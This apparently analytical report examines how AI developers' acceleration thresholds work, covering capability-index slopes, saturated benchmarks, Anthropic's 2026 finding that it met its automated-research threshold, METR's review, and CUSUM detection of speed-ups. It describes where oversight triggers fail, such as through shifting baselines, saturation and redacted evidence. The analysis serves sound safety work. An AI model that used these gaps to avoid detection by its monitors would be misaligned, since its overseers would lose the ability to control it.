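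### The speed-up of 2024

The trend had also broken before Mythos Preview. When Ho and colleagues ran their test on past models from all developers, it placed a breakpoint in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just short of their threshold of 2. METR's time horizons have doubled every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before, which gives a similar ratio of 1.75. Both measures show a substantial, lasting speed-up, but a rule that required exactly twice the earlier pace would not have triggered on either.

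Anthropic's trend line starts with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so almost all of its baseline comes after the break. Doubling that baseline would mean about four times the pace before 2024. A company that kept the older baseline would have been close to its threshold before it trained Mythos Preview. Each time a company moves its baseline forward, the baseline includes more of the recent, faster pace, and the trigger allows faster growth than before.

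The two indexes also measure different frontiers, since Epoch's trend covers all developers and Anthropic's covers only its own models. A company catching up after falling behind will show acceleration on its own index even if the field moves at a constant speed. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and may simply have caught up. At the time, outside estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend, but a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that those estimates only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they were not an independent check. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch's.

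### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes people. It also agrees fairly well with the index. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, using

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows each year by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

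Estimates from a few models are much less stable. *AI Is Building Itself* (2026), a blog post relaying Anthropic's figures, gives horizons of four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 early in 2026. The horizon doubled about every 2.7 months in the first of those years and about every four months in the second, so progress slowed if measured by these three models alone.

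METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR can measure. The longest task in the benchmark takes people about 30 hours. If 16 hours were the true figure, the horizon would have taken almost five months to double after Opus 4.6, slower than the trend. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, which would mean doubling in about five weeks. A rate trigger that treated the lower bound as the true figure would have shown a slowdown during what may have been the fastest gain so far.

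Requiring a higher success rate shortens a model's measured time horizon, making it more likely to fall within the range of METR's tasks. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was about six hours, well within that range. But the choice of success rate can also change how a model compares with the trend. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%.

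### A jump in one skill

A single dangerous skill can improve much faster than the index. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models must turn crashes found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, without the browser's outer defenses in place. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce known software flaws from a description, the two models scored 73.1% and 83.1%. Their scores on the overall index were only about four points apart.

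Part of the contrast could come from the shape of the curve, since scores on a benchmark with a steep slope can go from near zero to high over a small rise in capability. That can't explain the different results for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which have almost the same index score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 built a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. A slope trigger on the overall index would not distinguish between these two models. A developer concerned about cyberattacks needs a separate trend for that skill, which has even fewer hard tests.

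### What saturation does to a slope trigger

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench hacking challenge that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic stopped using Cybench with Opus 4.8 and CyberGym with Opus 5. Its tests of AI research skills are mostly saturated too. Opus 5 exceeded the top human performance threshold on all but two of them, and Anthropic no longer treats the suite as evidence that a model falls short of the company's risk thresholds.

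Outside testers are also short of hard tasks. According to Anthropic, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR wrote that it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. The model was strongest on tasks with clear measures of success and below expert level on tasks that required research judgment, which are also harder to score automatically.

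The index's error bars show the effect. Mythos Preview's interval extended 2.7 points below its score and 3.9 above, while Mythos 5.1's extended 3.8 below and 7.0 above. Saturated tests still provide good evidence that a model is at least as capable as its score suggests, but little evidence about how much more capable it might be. The full interval for Mythos 5.1 covers more than nine months of progress at the old slope.

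Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports how much the scores vary. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the resulting spread is about half the ordinary standard error unless it is corrected for this overlap. The method also can't account for skills that none of the benchmarks test.

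Estimating a slope magnifies this uncertainty when the models are released close together. Suppose two models come out three months apart, and each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus four points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and the standard error of the slope is 11 points a year, almost as large as the old slope. If the models come out a year apart, the standard error of the slope falls to 2.8 points a year. Scoring both models on the same benchmarks would cancel some of the error, but a slope estimated from only a few months of releases would still be too imprecise to be a good test of whether the rate of progress has doubled.

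Measurement errors can also mimic or hide a change in the pace of progress. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different processors, and repeated them on identical hardware. Mythos Preview's speedup was 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6 in the published results but almost 2 times in the repeated runs, so the error had hidden half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

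The obvious remedy is to add harder benchmarks, which the index can include as long as enough models are tested on both the old and new ones. But each addition can change past scores. Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between June and September, equivalent to more than a month and a half of progress. A developer using a slope trigger should therefore refit old and new models together and also report the slope on a fixed set of benchmarks, so that outsiders can see how much of any change comes from the new tests.

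The trigger also needs a rule for when measurement fails. If a developer can act only on a measured doubling, a model too capable for the existing tests to measure will never activate the trigger, however fast it improved. The developer could set a minimum number of benchmarks on which a new frontier model must score between, say, 20% and 80%. If too few benchmarks met this condition, the developer would treat the speed as unknown and apply the same precautions as for a doubling until it had built harder tests.

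## Developers' acceleration thresholds and the first one met

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold defined by a rate of progress. All three thresholds address the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Faster growth on a capability index is not enough to meet any of them, because the developer must also judge whether AI caused it.

### What the thresholds require

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the company meets its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

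- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to grow at double the baseline rate.
- The doubling holds against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
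- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The causal part of this test is fairly easy to meet, because Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI contributed substantially. The company singled out AI research partly because fast enough progress in that field could very quickly lead to every other danger in the policy.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Critical level for AI self-improvement in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace, for example a new generation every four weeks, must last for several months.

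The threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The framework doesn't put a number on that increase. The first version, from May 2024, gave a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example.

OpenAI has the highest speed threshold and the strictest consequence. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security around the model and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale internal use.

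Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models systematically for misalignment, and publish the results for outside review. The plan does not include a halt. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It says it can't commit to following this recommendation on its own.

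### Who or what caused the speed-up

Several causes can produce the same acceleration in a capability trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress in this way even if people did all the research behind it.

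The share of a speed-up that is due to AI can be written as

AI share = (r_now − r_0)/(r_now − r_old)

Here r_old is the earlier pace, r_now is the current pace, and r_0 is the pace the company would manage today with the same staff and compute but no help from AI. Suppose an index rose by 13.6 points a year and now rises by 27.2. If extra staff and better methods alone would have raised the pace to 24, AI accounts for 24% of the speed-up. If they would have raised it only to 16, AI accounts for 82%. The trend line is identical in both cases, and nobody can observe r_0 because no company runs a parallel operation without AI for comparison.

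An experiment can approximate r_0 on a small scale by having some people work without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in 2025. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. People willing to work without AI become harder to find as the tools improve. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, it reported that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downward (METR, 2026). Developers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't say reliably how long each task had taken.

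### Anthropic's four reasons in April 2026

Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview, which had bent its capability trend upward. In the model's system card, the company gave four reasons for judging that it had not crossed the threshold:

1. Staff involved in the advances behind the gains told interviewers that the advances came from human research.
2. Any help from AI had come from earlier models, so a bend caused by AI would implicate those models and not Mythos Preview.
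3. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic considered roughly a tenth of what doubling overall progress would take.
4. Early reports that the model had made major research contributions shrank when the company followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them. They are also better at detecting large contributions than small ones. If AI saves each researcher an hour on every experiment, nobody will name it as the source of a particular advance, even though all the advances arrive sooner. Similarly, the reports that turned out to be overstated are evidence against one large contribution from Mythos Preview, but not against thousands of small ones. METR had already objected that Anthropic was overlooking acceleration short of full automation in its May 2026 review of the company's February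 risk report, which covered the earlier Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the argument about earlier models backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one. Redwood treats this as a minor to moderate flaw. But it matters more for a rate trigger than for an ordinary safety test, because a rate trigger is meant to detect a change in the company's pace, whichever model caused it.

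The productivity survey drew the most criticism. Redwood complained that Anthropic had not published the question, how long people spent answering it, or how far the company believed the result. METR had found similar faults in the staff survey behind the February report: a small sample, coarse answer options, poor framing, and a missing response that Anthropic had counted as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

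In introducing its own survey on AI use, METR (2026) described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that are hard to study in any other way. Their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, so METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced.

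METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview may also have been right. METR later judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, which supports the April conclusion better than the survey did.

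### From staff output to progress

Anthropic was right that a fourfold gain in output doesn't produce a fourfold gain in progress. To estimate the difference, Redwood defines productivity strictly. A value of 4 means that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. The pace of research then depends on that speed L and on the compute available for experiments K, both measured relative to what they were before:

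research pace = L^0.55 × K^0.45

Researchers who think four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments. With L = 4 and no extra compute, the research pace is 4^0.55, or about 2.14. Redwood also estimates that research supplies about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs supply the rest:

progress = (2/3) × research pace + 1/3

That gives (2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76 times the old pace. The fourfold gain shrinks first because experiments need compute, and again because faster staff don't make the training runs any bigger.

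The result depends heavily on the exponent for labor. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, but it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent for labor | Progress if staff work 4× as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.09× | 3.7× |

With the highest exponent in the table, a true fourfold productivity gain would already have put Anthropic over its threshold. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the reported gain, which implies staff working around 40 times as fast. On Redwood's best guess, staff that fast would make progress 5.4 times as quick. For a 40-fold speedup to only double the pace of progress, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below the lowest value in the table. Either Anthropic thinks experiments depend far more on compute than Redwood thinks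 they do, or its survey wasn't measuring productivity in this strict sense.

Redwood doubted the survey's result and guessed that L was really about 1.55, which gives a pace of 1.18. Part of the confusion is that "four times as productive" can also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That figure is higher than L because nobody would have bothered to do some of those tasks without AI. Code counts have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Under Redwood's formula, doubling L would speed up progress by about 31%.

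OpenAI's threshold is much further away by the same formula. Making progress five times as fast would require staff to work about 34 times as fast, slightly beyond the range where Redwood trusts its equation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic's own figures were close to the threshold. Its public risk report that month put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version that it was plausible the factor exceeded two overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that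 most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists among METR's sources about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any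 conclusion on it.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer that Anthropic made during earlier talks, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

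Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main published measurement is the slope ratio on Anthropic's capability index, which came out as follows:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
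|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8× |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

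The assessment included models that Anthropic had never released, dated by when most employees could first use them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including these models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had recently published. It also made a lasting acceleration more plausible, because the released models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the earlier rate of progress.

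It is unclear from these numbers whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. The main estimate is just short of two, and its interval extends well to either side. METR also used a baseline that is easier to double, comparing recent progress with the average over nineteen months, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest stretch. METR warned that the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later gain. However, saturated benchmarks may understate recent progress.

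METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. This easily satisfies a policy that requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible.

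Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

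Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that had most informed METR's main conclusions about risk, though METR was free to publish the conclusions themselves. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same data might have reached a different figure. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

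One rough check is to estimate how much faster staff would have to work to produce a doubling. Cotra estimates that research would have to move two to three times as fast. Because she gives labor and compute equal weight, staff would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the research speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the staff speedup needed today at perhaps ten times. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the best internal model sped them up, and the average was about twelve times.

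Cotra finds the match surprisingly good and believes Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. But METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. If the twelvefold gain were real, Redwood's simpler formula, which doesn't account for easy ideas running out, would put progress at almost three times the old rate. The two figures agree only if ideas have become harder to find at about the rate Cotra assumes, or if the employees overestimated their speed, as the open-source developers did in 2025.

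### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it described its position on the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might recognize an acceleration only afterward |
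| 2 November | First amendment | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past recognized an acceleration only afterward |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the 2 November wording, in which Anthropic based its warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Eight days later, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). There it said it had based its determination that the threshold was met on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated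 any current model.

The system card and the second amendment are consistent because Anthropic assessed one finished model in the card and the company's pace in the amendment. It said the model was not close to replacing its researchers. But under the policy, a doubling of the pace counts whether the company observes it or only expects it. Suppose the old pace was 13.6 points a year and models up to Mythos 5.2 have raised it to 25. That is 1.84 times the old pace, so nobody has observed a doubling. If training data then lead staff to expect that the next models will raise the pace to 28, which is 2.06 times the old pace, that expectation is enough to meet the threshold.

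It makes sense to let expectations count because an index slope describes research that people finished months ago, so a company that waits for a measured doubling will act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them. Investors therefore learned that the threshold had been met, but not by how much or on what evidence.

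### What the determination changed

Development continued. Before February 2026, a determination like this could have forced a pause under Anthropic's original pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped the pledge that month, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

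The immediate effect was therefore on disclosure. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also begun several of the measures planned for this threshold before meeting it. Its internal search for jailbreaks, for example, had reached the planned standard in October.

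Under the policy, the main binding consequence of a model crossing the threshold is outside review. If the risk report on that model leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly unredacted version within a week of sending the report to its board. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They can publish criticism freely but can't disclose confidential details.

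The November determination may not trigger that rule yet. The rule applies to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, but the company has said this only about its future pace, not about any model it has built. If the next risk report, due by February 2027, covers only models like Mythos 5.2, the company could redact it heavily without having to get a full review. Its broader plan still calls for outside review at this threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand one at any time.

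One clause could still slow Anthropic down. If the company has built or will imminently build a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The November determination partly meets the condition on imminent models. The condition on competitors is much harder to meet because Anthropic would need to know what other companies are training in private, and outsiders can see little of that, as Anthropic's own unreleased models illustrate.

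## Detection delay and the cost of false alarms

Anthropic lets forecasts count toward its threshold because a measured slope reveals an acceleration late. The length of the delay depends partly on how many false alarms a developer will tolerate. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires without a real change of the kind it is meant to detect, and detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. In *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain that a rule designed for fast detection becomes "trigger-happy", while one designed too strictly to avoid false alarms reacts long after the change. Factory engineers began working on this problem about a century ago, and their mathematics also applies to capability scores.

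### The cumulative-sum test

The standard tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total of surprises:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is how far result t lies above its forecast, in standard deviations (σ) of the usual error. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary noise from piling up. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of poor results can't hide a later rise.

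If k = 0.5, h = 4 and seven results come in at 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.4, the running total is 0, 0, 0.7, 1.8, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.4, and the alarm fires at the seventh result. A jump rule set at three standard deviations would not have fired, because no result was more than 1.8 standard deviations above forecast.

To detect an acceleration, x_t should measure the gain from one model to the next instead of the score. A one-time jump then produces one large surprise, while an acceleration raises every surprise after it starts.

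The usual choice for k is half the shift the developer wants to catch, as Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) explain in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*. If errors follow a bell curve and the shift is Δ, an error of x adds Δ(x − Δ/2) to the evidence for a shift, which is positive only when x is more than half of Δ. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard. Both proofs assume independent results and a known distribution of errors before and after the change, neither of which developers have.

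### From tests to months

Engineers describe such a test by its average run length, the average number of results before an alarm. This average should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real shift. The table below takes values for k = 0.5 published by SAS, a statistics software company, and converts them to calendar time. The conversion assumes that a new frontier model appears every three months and that a 100-day training run has 50 evenly spaced checkpoints.

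| h | Results between false alarms | Results to catch a 1σ shift | Releases: years between false alarms | Releases: months to catch the shift | Training: runs between false alarms | Training: days to catch the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 29 | 19 | 2.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 84 | 25 | 6.7 | 17 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 233 | 31 | 19 | 21 |

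Doubling Anthropic's pace would shift its three-month gains by about one standard deviation. At the old slope of 13.6 points a year, doubling adds 3.4 points to each gain, or about 1.2 times the standard error of 2.8 points from the earlier example. This conversion is rough because an overestimate of one model's score inflates one gain and shrinks the next.

The usual factory settings make little sense for releases. With h = 4, a developer would get a false alarm only once every 84 years but would take more than two years to notice a doubling. By then the index would be 28 points ahead of the old trend, well beyond the 10.5-point safety buffer in the earlier example. With h = 2, false alarms would come once a decade, which any company could tolerate, but the index would still be 15 points ahead before the alarm. A developer that tracks only its own releases should therefore set a low threshold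 and still expect the alarm to come after the index has passed the buffer.

Within a training run, the same settings look much better, at least for a modest, lasting shift. With h = 4, the developer gets about one false alarm every seven runs and catches the shift in 17 days.

Lorden's theory also gives the price of caution. If γ is the average number of results between false alarms, the delay is roughly

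delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the information that each result provides about the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text that a language model is writing, explains the formula in terms of evidence. A false-alarm budget of γ requires ln γ units of evidence, and each result supplies D of them. For a bell curve that shifts by Δ standard deviations, D = Δ²/2, so a one-sigma shift supplies half a unit per result. Making false alarms ten times rarer then costs about 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 more results, which means 14 months of releases or nine days of training. The SAS figures agree closely. Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms 2.8 times rarer, which by the formula should cost 2.04 results, and the table gives 2.00.

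In the hallucination study, each token supplied about 3.5 units, seven times as much as a one-sigma shift. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. Frontier releases are noisier and far less frequent than tokens. A developer can't do much about the frequency, but it can reduce the noise. Halving the measurement error doubles Δ, the shift in standard deviations, and because D depends on the square of Δ, this cuts the delay to about a quarter.

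CUSUM doesn't replace the jump rule. JMP, a statistics software maker, compares a single three-sigma test with a CUSUM test using k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both tests detect changes in either direction.

| Size of shift | Results before an alarm, three-sigma test | Results before an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

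CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift four times as fast as the single test, but the single test is slightly faster for three-sigma shifts. These figures apply to shifts that last. If one model makes an unusually large gain and later models return to normal gains, the single test has only one chance to detect the jump.

### A baseline from eight models

The run lengths above assume that developers know the normal pace exactly, but in practice developers have to estimate it from a few past models. Anthropic fitted one of its trend lines to eight frontier models, which provide only seven gains between successive models.

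An error of a quarter of a standard deviation in the baseline is enough to make the test unreliable. If the estimated pace is that much too low, every later gain looks 0.25σ too large, and the average time between false alarms with h = 4 in the SAS table drops from 335 results to 77. If the seven gains have independent errors, the baseline has about a one in four chance of being at least this much too low, and the same chance of being at least this much too high. When it is 0.25σ too high, a one-sigma acceleration looks like 0.75σ and takes 13 models to detect instead of eight, which adds more than a year at one model every three months.

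Gandy and Kvaløy simulated a CUSUM test designed to give one false alarm per 100 results. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the true interval between false alarms could be far shorter than 100 results. The estimation error still had a substantial effect with 1,000 past results.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. For example, two developers might both use h = 4, one with a baseline 0.25σ too low and the other with a baseline 0.25σ too high. The first gets a false alarm every 77 results, and the second gets one about every 2,000 (interpolated from the SAS table). Their average run length is over 1,000, three times the intended 335, but the first developer gets false alarms more than four times as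 often as it planned.

Two studies of factory monitoring suggest how much data a reliable baseline needs. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples if the user needs a firm limit on false alarms, and *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends the same number for a test that tracks variability. At four frontier models a year, collecting 100 samples would take 25 years. Checkpoints accumulate faster, but 100 checkpoints from one training recipe may be a poor guide to the next recipe.

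Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy is to resample the past data many times, see how much the baseline varies, and raise the alarm threshold until, say, 90% of the resampled baselines would give at least the intended interval between false alarms. In their simulations, this lengthened the detection delay only modestly. But seven gains are too few for the method to work well, because resampling can't reveal variation that never occurred among them.

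### Hundreds of tests at once

Checkpoints solve the shortage of data but create the opposite problem. A three-sigma rule's one-in-740 chance of a false alarm, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives as 0.00135, adds up quickly. If a developer tracks 200 independent benchmarks at 50 checkpoints, it makes 10,000 comparisons per run, so it should expect

10,000 × 0.00135 = 13.5 false alarms per run

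If each one stopped training for two weeks, the pauses would add 189 days to a 100-day run.

Limiting false alarms to one in ten runs means cutting the chance of a false alarm per comparison to one in 100,000, which requires a threshold of about 4.3σ. The stricter threshold misses more real jumps. A jump of exactly 3σ has a 50% chance of crossing a 3σ threshold at any one checkpoint, but only a 10% chance of crossing 4.3σ. The calculation also assumes that ordinary results follow a bell curve far into the tail. A developer would need hundreds of thousands of ordinary results to check that directly, and real benchmark errors, such as a broken grader, can produce huge outliers.

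Real benchmarks are not independent either. For example, coding tests tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it bunches them. If the 200 benchmarks formed 20 groups of ten that moved identically, the 13.5 expected alarms would arrive in one or two batches. Staff would have fewer incidents to investigate, but each would look more convincing because ten tests had triggered at once.

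Requiring two alarms in a row on the same benchmark works better than raising the threshold. If errors at successive checkpoints are independent, a threshold of 2.7σ then gives the same rate of one false alarm in ten runs. A lasting three-sigma jump has a 37% chance of triggering this rule by the second checkpoint after the jump, compared with 20% for the single test at 4.3σ. However, the rule can never trigger at the first checkpoint after the jump.

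Benchmarks also differ in how noisy they are. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. If those 30 scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points, so a three-sigma rule would trigger at a rise of about 1.2 points. A single threshold for all benchmarks, say two points, would be too high for some and too low for others.

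Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 such models, varying either the starting weights or the order of the data. The benchmarks that were noisy between late checkpoints were mostly the same ones that were noisy between training runs, so a developer can find its noisiest benchmarks from a single run. Averaging scores over several checkpoints consistently improved predictions of large models' performance from small ones. Averaging four would halve the noise if their errors were independent, but a jump would take about a week of the 100-day run to show fully in the average.

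Dropping benchmarks also reduces false alarms. With 20 well-chosen tests instead of 200, the three-sigma rule would give 1.35 false alarms per run, and raising the threshold to 3.7σ would cut that to one in every ten runs. But a developer that drops the only test of some dangerous skill will have no alarm for it.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. If 20 of 1,000 models make a dangerous jump, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

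| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous jump | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No dangerous jump | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

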